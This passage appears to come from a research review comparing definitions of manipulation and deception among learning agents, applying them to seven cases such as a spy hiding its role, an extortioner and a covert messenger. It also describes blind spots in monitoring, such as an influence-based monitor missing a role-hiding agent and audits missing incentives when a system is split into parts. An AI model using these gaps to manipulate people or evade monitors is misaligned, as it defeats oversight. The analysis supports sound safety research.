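Nikkhoo and colleagues also count a robot as manipulative if it keeps paying others but ignores the payments it receives. This is an odd example of manipulation, because the robot is refusing to let others buy its cooperation. With such a robot, learning in the smallest Escape Room game took 12,500 episodes instead of 20,000.

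The party paying an incentive can also be a target of manipulation. In *The Limits of Manipulation within Personalized Incentive Policies* (2026), a regulator pays people to choose sustainable options, and a person who already prefers those options may gain by imitating someone who needs more encouragement.

In the model that Güçlü and colleagues study, a leader sets incentives using an estimate of the follower's type. Under one choice of costs, a follower of type 1 does best when the leader estimates its type as 5. The follower's cost per round is 0.32 when the estimate is accurate but only 0.18 when the estimate is 2, so the follower may gain by acting like a different type for a while. When the leader's learning rule was biased, a little of this misreporting also improved the leader's results by partly cancelling the bias, but more misreporting made them worse.

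### Seven cases

The tables below apply these definitions to seven shapers. The committed persuader is the prosecutor with his best test. The role-hider is a spy that votes like a loyal player, and its observers know that spies do this. The sender posing as random comes from the ultimatum game. The reciprocator plays tit-for-tat, and the extortioner keeps three quarters of the joint gain. Both use these strategies permanently against a naive learner. The contentless messenger sends a learner useless messages to lower the learner's reward. The payer makes real payments to a naive learner.

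Incentive and intent share a column because they give the same results. Ward's manipulation incentive shares a column with harm because all seven shapers influence their targets, so whether a shaper meets Ward's definition depends only on how it affects the target's payoff.

| Case | Incentive and intent | Covertness | Harm, and Ward's manipulation incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committed persuader | Yes. If convictions were guaranteed, any test would do. | No. The judge knows the test and the motive. | No, compared with no test. Yes, compared with a perfect one. |
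| Role-hider | Yes. If suspicion were fixed, it would cast the telltale vote. | No. Its role is secret, but its method isn't. | Yes, compared with a spy that gives itself away. |
| Sender posing as random | Yes. If acceptance were guaranteed, it would skip the generous opening offer. | Yes. The receiver can't represent the plan. | Yes, if refusing would have brought better offers. No, compared with no offers. |
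| Reciprocator | Yes, if trained. If the target's cooperation were guaranteed, it would defect. | Yes, but the target would still cooperate if it knew. | No. The target gets −1 a round instead of −2. |
| Extortioner | Yes, for the same reason. | Yes, but the target would still cooperate if it knew. | No, compared with mutual defection. Yes, compared with tit-for-tat. |
| Contentless messenger | Yes. Its messages affect its reward only through the target. | Yes. The target treats the messages as part of its surroundings. | Yes, compared with silence. |
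| Payer | Yes. If cooperation were guaranteed, it would stop paying. | Yes, if the recipient sees only its total reward, but knowing wouldn't change its choice. | No. The agent at the lever ends up 1 ahead. |

| Case | Deception in causal games | Category used by Smith and colleagues | Influence on the target's next action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committed persuader | Yes, for the 30 innocent people the judge convicts. | Persuasion, with true evidence. | High: 0.67, against 0.61 for a perfect test. |
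| Role-hider | Yes, whenever others treat it as loyal. | None. Informed observers know how little its votes reveal. | None through beliefs about its role. |
| Sender posing as random | Yes. The receiver responds as it would to a truly random sender. | Deception, if a misleading offer counts as false information. | Some, as for any sender whose offers vary. |
| Reciprocator | No. The target treats its strategy as fixed, and it is. | Coercion, if defecting in return counts as imposing a cost. | None, if the target ignores the last move. |
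| Extortioner | No, for the same reason. | Coercion, on the same condition. | None, if the target ignores the last move. |
| Contentless messenger | No. The target can see the true state. | None. It gives no information, true or false, and makes no threat. | Some, if the target's network reacts to the messages. |
| Payer | No. The payment is what it seems. | None. It offers a benefit, and coercion involves costs. | None until the recipient has learned from the payment. |

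### Why the definitions disagree

The incentive and intent criteria don't distinguish between the seven cases, because each involves a shaper, which by definition chooses its behaviour for the effect on the target. The intent criterion does separate shapers from a naive learner, whose policy would be the same if nobody else were learning.

The definitions disagree about the committed persuader because they treat belief differently. The judge correctly believes that a defendant with a "guilty" reading is guilty with probability 0.5. In a causal game, however, her belief is defined by how she acts. She convicts, as she would if she had seen the crime, so she counts as believing that every innocent person she convicts is guilty. A stricter standard of proof would make these cases rarer but wouldn't eliminate them.

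Smith and colleagues look at the information the sender provides, and the prosecutor's report is true. Their approach is better for deciding whether someone lied to the judge, while the causal definition is better for finding people harmed by a decision that someone else wanted to be wrong.

The role-hider also counts as deceptive in a causal game, but its measured influence is zero because other agents learn nothing from its votes. A monitor that checked only for large influence would miss the role-hider and flag a teammate whose honest signals everyone follows.

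Harm is the only criterion that separates the reciprocator from the extortioner, and it does so only if the baseline is fair cooperation. Whether either of them coerces the target also depends on a baseline. Defecting in return penalizes the target if players normally cooperate, but only withholds a benefit if they normally defect. Unlike either of them, a shaper that stops rewarding cooperation once the target cooperates can meet the causal definition of deception, because the target wrongly acts as though the rewards will continue.

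Most of the definitions that refer to the target's beliefs do not cover the contentless messenger, which tells no lies and makes no threats. But it has an incentive to influence the target, and it does so intentionally, covertly and harmfully. The sender posing as random can also meet all four of these conditions, but only if harm is measured against what the receiver could have obtained by refusing. The extortioner can meet them only if harm is measured against tit-for-tat. Even taken together, the four conditions can therefore count hard bargaining as manipulation.

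A real payment doesn't meet the causal definition of deception or fit any of Smith and colleagues' three categories, because paying an agent to cooperate changes what is best for it, and it responds correctly. A fake payment is harder to classify. If the target's learning rule treats the payment as real, the target acts as though it had earned something valuable, which resembles a false belief. But a simple learner has no separate belief about what its reward stands for, so tampering is probably the better description.

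### What one can compute without knowing an agent's mind

Developers can check for an incentive to manipulate before training starts, because the diagram follows from the environment and the reward. They also need to consider the training data. Carroll and colleagues point out that a language model may learn manipulation by imitating people, even if its objective doesn't reward manipulation.

The result of the path test also depends on how one divides a system into agents. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) gives the example of an actor that chooses actions and a critic that predicts their rewards. If one draws them as two agents, the path test detects no incentive in either to influence the environment, although the system as a whole has one. D-BOS also trains a policy using a critic, so an auditor who drew its parts separately could miss the incentive to shape beliefs.

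Measuring influence requires the target's policy, or a model of that policy learned from the target's behaviour. Measuring harm or Ward's manipulation incentive requires the target's payoffs and a baseline that somebody has to choose. None of the three measurements requires knowing what the shaper intends.

The definitions of intent and causal deception require the shaper's utilities and what it expects its actions to do. For an agent trained by reinforcement learning, the training reward is a natural substitute for its utility. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) explains that intention concerns why an agent chose its policy, while an instrumental control incentive concerns whether optimal policies would benefit from controlling a variable. The two share graphical criteria, so a diagram can rule out both but can't show that a trained agent has the intention.

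One test is to retrain the shaper with the target's response held fixed. If the spy then goes back to casting the telltale vote, its restraint depended on what others would think. This is feasible in a small game but much harder for a large language model, whose training combines imitation with several kinds of reward and is too expensive to repeat for every suspected case.

Covertness and belief depend on the target, so they can't be determined from the shaper alone. The categories used by Smith and colleagues also depend on why the target complied. If a model receives both a threat and a good argument and then agrees, we can't tell from its agreement alone which of them worked.
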